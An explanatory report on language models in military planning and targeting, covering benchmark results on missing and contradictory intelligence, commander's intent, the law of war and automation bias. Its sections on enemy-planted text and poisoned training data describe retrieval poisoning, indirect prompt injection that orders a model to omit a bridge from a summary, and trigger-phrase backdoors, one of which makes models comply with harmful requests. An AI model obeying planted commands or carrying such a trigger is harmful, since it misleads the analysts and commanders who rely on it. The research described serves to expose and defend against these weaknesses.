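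*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) explains why armies want language models. With older systems, engineers had to specify in advance how to filter and rank the hundreds of feeds a battle station may receive, or train the software on clean, standardised data that probably don't exist in sufficient quantity. A language model can take instructions in plain words and read reports in almost any format. Few experiments have used military material to test how well it copes when those reports are wrong.

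### The WARBENCH experiment

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle missing and contradictory intelligence. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, using databases of wars and of Red Cross legal cases. They replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions, and discarded scenarios that models seemed to remember from training. In each scenario, the model plays a commander who must write a plan.

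One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels hold a six-storey building above a supply road, and a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands across a courtyard behind it. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, was given the complete scenario and wrote a plan that barred tanks from firing at the building in case it collapsed onto the hospital. But the plan also mistakenly called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, some of which were parked in the courtyard between the building and the hospital.

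Li and colleagues scored each plan out of ten, then divided the total by ten:

| Category | Points | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | 0–3 | The plan identifies all the priority targets |
| Resource allocation | 0–3 | The plan assigns forces in the best way |
| Timing | 0–2 | The plan puts its steps in the best order |
| Force preservation | 0–2 | The plan gives its own troops the best protection |

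The researchers tested nine models: three commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three large open models and three small enough to run on a laptop. Each model first received the complete scenarios, then versions with 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the sentences removed. In a further set, the researchers replaced the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

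Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the complete scenarios:

| Version of the scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6's score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% of sentences removed | 0.82 |
| 40% of sentences removed | 0.74 |
| 60% of sentences removed | 0.52 |
| 40% of facts replaced with conflicting reports | 0.48 |

The score of Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the nine models, fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40 percent of the facts it was given were contradictory. Across the models, scores dropped only slightly when a few sentences were missing and much more when many were, while even a few conflicting reports lowered them sharply.

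Li and colleagues also read the models' plans and found that the models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification when more than 40 percent of the text had been removed. When details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, the models often just compared the numbers. Given conflicting reports, they tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other. An officer who read only the resulting plan would not know that the reports disagreed.

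### How much of the fall would affect any reader

Missing information would hurt a human planner too, and some simple arithmetic suggests how much. Suppose every fact appears twice in a scenario and the score is proportional to the share of facts that the planner gets right. If the experimenters remove a share r of the sentences at random, a fact disappears only when both of its sentences do. The expected score is then

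0.84 × (1 − r²)

This gives 0.81, 0.71 and 0.54 when 20, 40 and 60 percent of the sentences are missing. Claude's scores were 0.82, 0.74 and 0.52.

When 40 percent of the statements are false, both statements of a fact are true 36 percent of the time, and one is true and the other false 48 percent of the time. A planner who picks at random between conflicting statements would get 36 + 24 = 60 percent of the facts right and score 0.50, compared with Claude's 0.48.

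Nobody has published a count of how often the scenarios repeat their facts, and many other explanations could fit four numbers. Still, the arithmetic supports the observation that models pick a report arbitrarily. It also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a threshold, because a planner of constant skill could produce much the same curve.

An officer who could not tell which of two equally credible reports was right would also have to guess, but could point out the conflict and ask for another look at the site. The rubric awards no points for doing so, and the sample prompt discourages it by requiring a detailed plan.

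The study has no scores for human planners, so it can't show whether officers would do better. Its rubric also assumes that there is one best set of targets and one best use of forces, although experienced commanders can disagree about both. Three of the nine language models under test also did the scoring. The researchers compared model judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but only on legal verdicts, not on the quality of plans. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, but the research group Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.4 Pro to 5 March.

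Most of these faults matter less when comparing a model with itself, because the same judges scored its plans before and after the reports changed. So the evidence that contradictory reports made plans worse is fairly good. The size of the effect is less certain, and anonymised text scenarios can't show how large it would be in a real headquarters.

### A newer test with staff documents

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than any in WARBENCH. The task was mission analysis, the stage of US military planning when a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents. They deliberately left gaps, marked some reports as unconfirmed and included conflicting figures from different sources.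 Each model wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, and another model checked it against 74 to 170 requirements that the experts had written.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of these items right. On average, the models included 58 percent of the required points that were stated outright in a single document, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those they had to infer. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners" although a table in the packet named seven governments.

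The experts also listed specific mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident attribution as confirmed. Models made these mistakes in more than a quarter of the cases where they could have, and in 44 percent of such cases in the brief's section on known facts. If that rate is right, a commander who relies on such a brief will often mistake a doubtful report for an established one.

The 44 percent figure may be too high, though. In a trial of the scoring, four human planners and the judging model assessed the same briefs. If their verdicts on 42 possible mistakes are taken at face value, a majority of the planners found a mistake in 7 cases and the model found one in 19. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to a confusing format in which a "pass" meant that the mistake was present, and they corrected thirteen items before the main test.

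MA-Bench has no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. It also doesn't vary the number of contradictions, so, unlike WARBENCH, it can't isolate their effect. Other recent tests address different questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 prompts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models played a strategy game against a partly hidden opponent.

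### When a document contradicts what the model learned

The remaining experiments used civilian material, so applying their results to targeting is an inference. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict a language model can face. Two documents may disagree, a document may contradict what the model learned in training, or the model may have learned things that contradict each other.

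Studies have found that when supplied documents contradict a model's training, the model can rely too much on either one. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse when they had to give answers that contradicted what they had learned, except in tasks that needed no knowledge. But *MillStone* (2025) summarises a large 2024 experiment, ConflictBank, in which models readily accepted supplied evidence, especially when it matched what they had learned. Larger models also favoured items placed later in the sequence. A summary of our warehouse's file might therefore change if the software put the reports in a different order.

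A language model can give an outdated answer even when it has also learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined such cases in four open models, mostly questions about who holds a particular position. Adding a date to the question brought out the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of them. An analyst who asks a model who commands a brigade may thus get the name of last year's commander, especially if the question doesn't include today's date.

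*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence in different languages and found accuracy lowest where they had no reliable knowledge of their own. A commercial model has probably learned nothing about an obscure warehouse, so it is likely to accept a false report about one. With a famous naval base, the model might instead discount a correct report that the base has closed, because its training data contains years of old news about it.

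### When a document is out of date

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether models notice that a document no longer applies. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which an accepted answer had changed. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked them again with one outdated document added.

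A document containing only a year and a sentence of old advice led one Llama model to abandon 30 percent of its correct answers and one Qwen model to abandon 37 percent. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66 and 75 percent. These figures come from only about 50 questions per model. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

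An army might well give a similar instruction, because telling a model to rely on the supplied reports is an obvious way to stop it from inventing facts. This works well when the reports are right. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of Ahmed and colleagues' trials.

For 50 of the reversals, the team kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date of the question, setting it before or after the reversal. The dates alone had a modest effect. When the prompt also included the date the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when this date was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a table. Smaller models improved less.

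Large models can therefore apply an expiry date, but they often don't treat an old date as a reason for doubt. Medical authorities announce when they withdraw advice, but target records rarely have a known expiry date, because an army doesn't tell its enemy when it leaves a warehouse.

Ranking documents by recency as well as relevance gives only partial protection. A program that did this cut the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking, and an old target record could also rise if a clerk had recently reformatted it.

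### Text that an enemy has planted

Intelligence services read a lot of text that the enemy wrote, including intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts. If a language model summarises this material, the enemy can write text to mislead the model as well as the analyst.

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker can write a false passage that closely matches a likely question, so that the search selects it and the model repeats its claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of attack. The planted passage can also contain a command, such as an order to leave a certain bridge out of the summary. Greshake and colleagues (2023) called this indirect prompt injection and studied it in commercial applications. The attack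 can work because the model receives the analyst's request and the planted command as one stream of text and may follow both.

Neither attack has a published success rate on a military system, where filters and restricted sources might stop many attempts. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, a plain sentence with no attempt at persuasion overturned about a third of the correct answers, which suggests that reliance on supplied documents is a real weakness. However, the person asking the question told the model to follow the document, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would obey a command inside the document.

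Human readers can miss forgeries too. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, cites a very small experiment in which professional threat hunters judged most machine-written fake reports on cyber threats to be true, and accepted them as often as genuine reports. The review also found that researchers had studied verification less than any other stage of such investigations.

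### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant documents before training, because developers collect much of a language model's training text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many documents such an attack needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

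Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. One hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was

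250 × 1,680 tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

The poisoning only made the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, and they wrote normally the rest of the time. An analyst would notice gibberish at once. A model that silently left a unit out of its summary whenever a certain phrase appeared in a report would be more useful to an enemy, but Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

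The team also tested two other behaviours in smaller experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In the other, a trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The team did not test whether poison from the first stage of training survives the later training that companies give a model before release. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

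The experiment on harmful requests may be the most relevant to armed forces, because it poisoned the data used in fine-tuning, which customers can use to adapt a finished model with their own examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this would be. If the result carries over to intelligence reports, an army can't rely on having many genuine reports to dilute a few planted ones.

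## Why commander's intent, ambiguity and context are hard to write into software

US joint doctrine defines commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. This statement lets subordinates act without further orders when events no longer follow the plan. A lieutenant whose only order is to hold a crossroads has little guidance once the enemy drives around it. If she also knows the purpose is to protect a supply column, she can leave the crossroads and go wherever the column is in danger.

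Commander's intent is part of a style of leadership that the US military calls mission command. According to Breaking Defense (2019), leaders set a very clear aim and leave subordinates considerable freedom in how to reach it, because intelligence is never entirely accurate, conditions change and communications fail. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) quotes the Army's manual, under which this requires competent people with "mutual trust and shared understanding". When commanders can count on that understanding, they leave a lot out of their instructions.

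In March 1945 the American general William Hoge had orders to turn south along the Rhine and meet another American army. His troops found a railway bridge still standing at Remagen, and he sent them across it, which gave the Allies their first bridgehead over the river. Few had expected to find a bridge intact, but Hoge knew that the army would have to cross somewhere.

### Two ways to close a bridge

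An optimiser is a program that compares options and picks the one with the best score. Someone must first give it the options, a way to measure each outcome, a weight for each measure and any limits it must respect. The review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* describes how planners can use a Markov decision process to recommend a course of action. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. The review notes that commanders usually see only part of the situation. Better sensors can improve their estimate of it, but a person still has to set the rewards.

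Suppose a commander intends to deny the enemy a bridge until Friday and to use it afterwards. Her staff can destroy the bridge or blow craters in the road leading to it. They estimate the chance that each option keeps the enemy off the bridge until Friday, and the chance that their own forces can use it after that. The software then calculates

score = denial + w × later use

where w is the weight of later use compared with denial.

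| Option | Denial | Later use | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bridge | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Crater the approach | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

Cratering gives up 15 points of denial and gains 90 points of later use, so it becomes the better choice when w exceeds 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17. The commander never stated that number and may never have thought about it.

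Replacing the weight with a limit doesn't help, because the commander didn't state a limit either. If the staff tell the software to maximise later use while keeping denial above 0.90, it will destroy the bridge, but if they set the limit at 0.75, it will crater the road.

The right weight also changes with events. If headquarters cancels the advance that was to use the bridge after Friday, later use is worth nothing, so w falls to zero and destroying the bridge becomes the better choice, even though every probability in the table is still correct. Complete and current data on the bridge and the enemy would not reveal this change, because it is a change in what the commander wants. By contrast, if the enemy's tanks turn away on Wednesday, software that receives this new data can lower the chance of a crossing and recommend leaving the bridge alone.

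A subordinate might also think of an option that nobody listed, such as placing charges under the bridge and firing them only if tanks appear. That option has its own risks. The Germans at Remagen kept their bridge open for their retreating troops, and it remained standing when they finally set off the charges.

### Legal terms that require judgement

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose software correctly predicts that a strike on our warehouse would destroy 30 rockets and kill four people in the flats upstairs. Those predictions would not settle whether four deaths are excessive, because the law gives no formula for weighing rockets against lives. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia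 for the UN war crimes prosecutor thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably disagree about how much weight to give military advantage and harm to civilians.

Software can easily apply a maximum number of civilian deaths per strike, such as the one Israel's army reportedly set in Gaza. But the law requires attackers to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack, and a fixed limit is the same whether the target is a senior commander or a new recruit.

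An attacker must take "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on circumstances. A commander with an hour and a spare drone can look at the warehouse again, while one whose troops are under rocket fire from it may have no time. If the commander chose to hurry, people can reasonably disagree about whether a second look was feasible.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. Many journeys fall between these two, and the United States doesn't accept all of the guidance. Even if software had accurate data on the driver's cargo and route, someone would still have to decide which journeys count as taking a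 direct part.

Software can still apply parts of the law. It can block strikes on listed hospitals or warn that a school stands at the target coordinates. It can also learn from lawyers' past opinions to predict what a typical lawyer would say, though that prediction would be least reliable in cases where lawyers disagree.

### An armed man at a wedding

When a drone films a man with a rifle, how much the rifle raises the chance that he is a fighter depends on who else in the area carries one. Suppose, for illustration, that one man in a hundred is a fighter and 90 percent of fighters carry rifles. In a city where 1 percent of non-fighters carry rifles, seeing the rifle raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1 percent to about 48 percent. At a rural wedding where 60 percent of non-fighters carry them, it raises the chance only to about 1.5 percent. The detector's output is "man with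 rifle" in both places, which is correct but doesn't distinguish between them.

In July 2002 a US gunship attacked a wedding party in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, and Afghan officials counted 48 dead. Villagers said guests had been firing into the air in celebration, while the US military said its aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire.

More data would help more here than it did with the bridge. If somebody enters the wedding and local customs into the software, it can use the second calculation. But designers can't list every circumstance that might change what a rifle means, so the software may not have a field for the one that matters. Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, criticises the Pentagon's intelligence programmes for treating the ambiguities of life on the ground as noise around a clear signal. Treating the wedding as noise would remove the explanation for the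 rifle.

Correctly identifying a target does not always settle whether to shoot. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled that he once held his fire on an enemy soldier, a lawful target, because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a system can correctly identify lawful targets and still miss reasons for sparing them, since nobody can train it on every factor that might matter.

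Wood and Rebera add that human judgement is hard to codify, because otherwise engineers would probably have coded it already. This argument is weak, since engineers may not have managed it yet, and a learned model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. Wood and Rebera don't oppose using such systems, provided that the people in charge have good judgement and know enough about how the systems work. They also point out that judgement can run short, which is a serious concern for a staff with about a minute for each target.

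### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which software does well, from judgement. According to Georgia Tech's summary of their argument, a decision needs data about the situation, a prediction based on those data, a judgement about which action best fits the decision-maker's goals and values, and the action itself. In the bridge example, the four probabilities are predictions, and w, which the example lacks, is a judgement.

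In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, because a prediction is of little use without them. Suppose a staff spends ten minutes judging each proposed target. If software raises the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000 a day, judging them takes 167 hours of work instead of 17. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that people will matter more in a war with AI and warn that armies may lack both the data and the judgement.

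The distinction helps to separate errors in data from difficulties of judgement. At Minab the data were wrong, but the judgement was easy, since nobody has argued that the school was a lawful target. Correcting a target database solves that kind of problem, but it doesn't settle the judgement about the bridge, where the data are already good.

The economic argument shows what an army needs, but an army may not act on it. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff while expanding its use of Maven. The line between prediction and judgement can also move. If software can learn to predict a particular commander's decisions, part of her judgement becomes a prediction task.

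### Whether software can find the best explanation

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023) argue that command in war requires abduction, which means reasoning to the explanation that best accounts for a particular set of facts. They argue that machine learning relies instead on induction, drawing a general pattern from many cases, and that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. If they are right, more data and computing power will never make software a good commander.

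Suppose trucks arrive at our warehouse at three every morning. A model trained on past cases might calculate that most buildings with such traffic held weapons. An analyst might remember that bakeries deliver before dawn and ask whether the warehouse sells bread, even if no earlier case involved a bakery. The analyst's kind of reasoning is called abduction, and *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article published by the CIA, describes it as the most common type of inference in intelligence work.

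The premise about abduction is therefore sound, but the conclusion that software can't do it is doubtful. Models learn by induction, but that doesn't settle what they can produce once trained. For example, a language model asked about the trucks can suggest a bakery. Engineers were also working on the problem before Hunter and Bowen wrote. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes a programme at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build software that generates rival interpretations of confusing and possibly deceptive information. A company working with DARPA admitted that no such method yet worked at scale.

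Suggesting explanations is easier than choosing the right one. In tests so far, the models in WARBENCH often chose arbitrarily between conflicting reports, and those in MA-Bench missed most of the points they had to infer. These results show that current models do this badly, but they don't rule out improvement. People also choose the wrong explanation, as the drone crews in Kabul did in 2021.

### Experience, values and mercy

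In the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making, a person observes, orients, decides and acts, then begins again. Armed forces often cite the loop as a reason to decide faster. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, stresses orientation, the step at which people interpret what they see through their culture, experience and new information. Orientation also affects what they look for next. For example, an officer who grew up around weddings where guests carry guns will look for signs of a wedding before deciding that an armed group is a militia.

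Johnson argues that an optimised algorithm can't encode everything people care about, including compassion and mercy. A real enemy also changes the rules, so the goals engineers gave the software may no longer fit. He expects AI to be useful for data-heavy routine work such as logistics and satellite navigation, but says even routine orders in a fast urban battle need people who can improvise.

This is a strong case against an optimiser with fixed weights, the kind that fails at the bridge. Johnson wrote before chatbots became widespread, and most of his examples are systems trained for games or narrow tasks. A current language model can discuss mercy at length and may recommend it. Experiments are needed to show whether it would do so consistently and for reasons a commander would accept.

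Johnson also argues that relying on software could leave a commander less prepared for when it fails, even if the software reflected her main priorities. Better models would not resolve this concern. He presents no experiment that tests this claim about people.

### Questions with no answer in the data

*AI for Military Decision Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders. It examines whether the systems' tasks are well defined, whether the data support their conclusions and how people will use them. It warns that some uncertainty can't be removed, especially about what an enemy will do.

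An earlier paper, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), explains this with a coin. Enough flips will establish that a coin is fair, but they won't reveal how it will land next. An enemy can be harder to predict because he reacts. If he learns that the software predicts he will take the northern road, he can take the southern one. The paper contrasts such an enemy with the weather, which obeys fairly well-understood physical laws but can still be predicted reliably only about a week ahead. It also cites research showing that few models of battle, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

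This uncertainty affects the probabilities in the bridge example as well as the weight. The 0.80 figure for cratering depends partly on how hard the enemy tries to fill the craters, and he may try harder if he sees that his opponents want to keep the bridge.

Plans are also hard to check afterwards. Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, writes in *From Reliability to Fit* that a failed plan may have been the best one available and that a successful one may have rested on a false correlation. A plan with a 70 percent chance of success fails three times in ten, and an army fights each battle only once. Pfaff therefore thinks that accuracy scores suit software that identifies vehicles but not software that predicts intentions. He would judge the staff and software together by whether they notice changes and revise their explanations. This is sensible, but he gives no scale for comparing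 two systems.

### COA-GPT and intent in plain words

Language models may offer a way around the missing weight. A commander can write that her troops need the bridge after Friday, and a model may select craters without anyone assigning a number. The model still has to trade one aim against the other, but the trade-off now depends on patterns learned in training and on the wording of the order, so nobody can inspect it directly.

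Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tried something close to this in *COA-GPT* at the US Army Research Laboratory. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a mission in ordinary English, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit on both sides and its position. A second version used a model that could also read a map image. The software proposed several courses of action within seconds, and a person could choose one and ask for changes.

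The test used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Each plan earned 10 points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge. The researchers also counted casualties on both sides. They report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than an expert human and programs trained by trial and error, and that its plans matched the commander's intentions more closely.

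COA-GPT is impressively fast, but there is much less evidence about how well it handles intent. Its mission instructions were to move, destroy and seize, with no explanation of what the operation was for. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave it the same human feedback each time. They first told it to send both aircraft units against the enemy's aircraft, then told it which unit should control one bridge and where the others should go. Because these were direct orders, the test measured how well COA-GPT followed instructions and how well its plans scored, but not whether it could infer an unstated purpose.

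Each unit also kept to its first command throughout the simulation. Commanders write an intent for when the plan stops working, but in this test no subordinate could depart from the plan.

The score had fixed weights. A plan that destroyed six enemy units and lost five friendly ones earned 10 points from the fighting, the same as one that destroyed a single enemy unit without loss, though a commander who had to fight again the next day would see a large difference between the two plans. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025) notes that the metrics also leave out civilians, morale and long-term consequences, and compares them with the body counts that US forces used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, so a poor measure of success also produced false data. In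 a later survey, only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

Gallitelli still sees considerable advantages. A human staff usually has time to develop two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can produce dozens. Having more options is a good answer to the problem of the missing weight, because a commander who sees one plan that destroys the bridge and another that craters the road can choose between them without calculating w. This works if both plans are among the options, the software describes their effects correctly and she has time to read them.

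A fairer test of whether a model can infer intent would imply the purpose in details that a competent officer would notice. Researchers could write 50 orders in which only the supply schedule shows that trucks must cross a bridge on Saturday, and another 50 with no such traffic. Models and officers would plan from the same documents. A model that inferred the purpose would keep the bridge intact mainly in the first set, while one that simply tended to spare bridges would do so equally often in both.

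### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions that trusted experts disagree about. Much of its published research concerns medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first. Its researchers try to make software decide as a particular kind of person would.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios, each with a question and several answers that reflect different priorities. *ALIGN* (2025), which uses the same scenarios, lists six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for the same patient, considering what patients morally deserve, and doing the most good overall. If a helicopter has one seat left, a medic who wants to save the most lives might give it to the patient most likely to survive, while one who values continuing care might give it to the patient she is already treating.

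The researchers describe the desired attribute in the prompt, ask the model the same question several times and combine its answers in a weighted vote. Their accuracy score measures how often the model picks the answer labelled with that attribute. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which the programme also funded, extended the approach beyond medicine to health insurance choices.

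This work challenges the claim that values can't be written into software at all. Johnson's list includes compassion and mercy, and a program that can give fairness more or less priority encodes at least a rough version of one value. The work also blurs Goldfarb and Lindsay's boundary, because the software predicts what a person with given priorities would judge best.

But the researchers choose the attribute before the model answers. In the bridge example, that is like telling the software the value of w and checking whether it picks the matching option. Recognising that w has changed is a harder task.

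Software could try to learn w from a commander's earlier choices. If she chose to crater the road in our example, her w was above 0.17. Suppose that at another bridge cratering offered only 0.60 for denial, with the other figures unchanged, and she chose destruction. The two options are equal there when w is 0.35/0.90, or about 0.39, so her w was below that. Together the two choices put w between 0.17 and 0.39, but only if she valued later use equally both times. The range would not be valid if, for example, the second bridge led nowhere useful.

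### AI and decentralised command

Some military writers expect AI to strengthen mission command. Matei and Reed argue that too much information makes decisions worse and that junior leaders need only the part relevant to their task. In their scheme, detailed reports flow up from the field, software organises them, and short guidance that reflects the commander's intent flows back down. A captain who doesn't have to read hundreds of messages has more time to think about the purpose of her mission.

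In the paper's opening scene, a Ukrainian intelligence officer sees an alert about a suspected armoured column, with a suggestion that the site may be an artillery staging point. He requests a strike without reading the underlying reports. If the software has filtered them well, he has saved valuable minutes. But somebody had to decide what counted as relevant, and that depends on the purpose. A filter set to find armour could leave out a report that his own side needs the road tomorrow, or that the heat signatures come from families sheltering in the ravine.

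The evidence Matei and Reed cite is mostly about speed and compatibility. They relay public reports that Maven cut one satellite-image task from 12 hours to less than a minute, and that Ukraine's DELTA system worked with 15 command systems from ten countries in a 2024 exercise. They also write that the US Army's new command network improved the quality of decisions in an exercise, but they give no measure of it. None of these results shows whether junior leaders became better at departing from a plan for the right reasons.

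The same network can also weaken subordinates' independence. Matei and Reed acknowledge that a detailed live picture may tempt senior commanders to interfere in small decisions, and Johnson shares this concern about "tactical generals". A general who can see every vehicle on a screen may stop explaining the purpose of an operation and start giving directions. Subordinates would then have little to guide them if the network failed.

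## Whether people who supervise the system notice bad data

Armed forces often respond to concerns about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves each strike. That approval protects civilians from a bad record only if the person can tell the record is bad. Researchers have tested how people handle wrong advice from a machine, mostly with students and volunteers.

### What a supervisor needs

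The software might recommend a strike on a warehouse that once held rockets but now holds a food market. The captain who has to approve the strike needs to know where the label "rocket store" came from, including who reported the rockets and when.

She can't tell from provenance what the building is now. To find out, she needs a source that doesn't draw on the record, such as new drone footage, a public map or a town resident, and time to consult it. In 72 seconds, the time per decision in the earlier calculation for the 18th Airborne Corps, she could open a public map but probably couldn't get a drone to the site.

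She also needs the authority to refuse without proving that the building is civilian. If her superiors expect her to approve the strike unless she can show a fault, information missing from the file makes approval more likely.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a similar list from the political theorist Elke Schwarz. The list includes adequate information about the target, the system and the context, a well-tested system, trained operators and the chance to intervene in time. It doesn't require any of this information to come from outside the system, and a stale record can mislead a supervisor who has everything else on the list.

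### Three approvals from one database

If the captain checks the recommendation against the target database, she will find "rocket store" there too, because the software took the label from that database. Like the copied report in the earlier calculation, her check adds no evidence.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommended targets rest on stale records. A reviewer who checks every recommendation against the database finds none of the ten, because the database contains the same stale records. Two more reviewers using that database also find none. A reviewer who has new pictures and recognises 80 percent of the changed sites finds eight. A second such reviewer would probably find the other two, unless both reviewers miss them for the same reason, such as a warehouse roof that hides the market now inside.

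Independent checks also raise false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly doubts 5 percent of the 990 sound records, she reports about 58 doubts, of which eight are justified. Resolving them takes 29 hours at half an hour each. A commander who has seen six out of seven doubts prove unfounded may begin to override them, so a reviewer's authority to refuse matters as much as her access to pictures.

### The aircraft test in nine countries

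*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military advice from machines. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden.

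After each answer, most participants received a second opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the opinion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, harder rounds raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as "extensively tested" raised it by 1.7 points. People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

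Knowledge of AI had a less regular effect. The estimated switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent for those with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. The estimate for people with the most background is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

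These rates combine switches after good and bad advice, so they don't show how often people followed wrong advice. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little to lose by taking advice, so it is hard to call their switching a bias.

### Cadets at West Point

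In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the features they could see.

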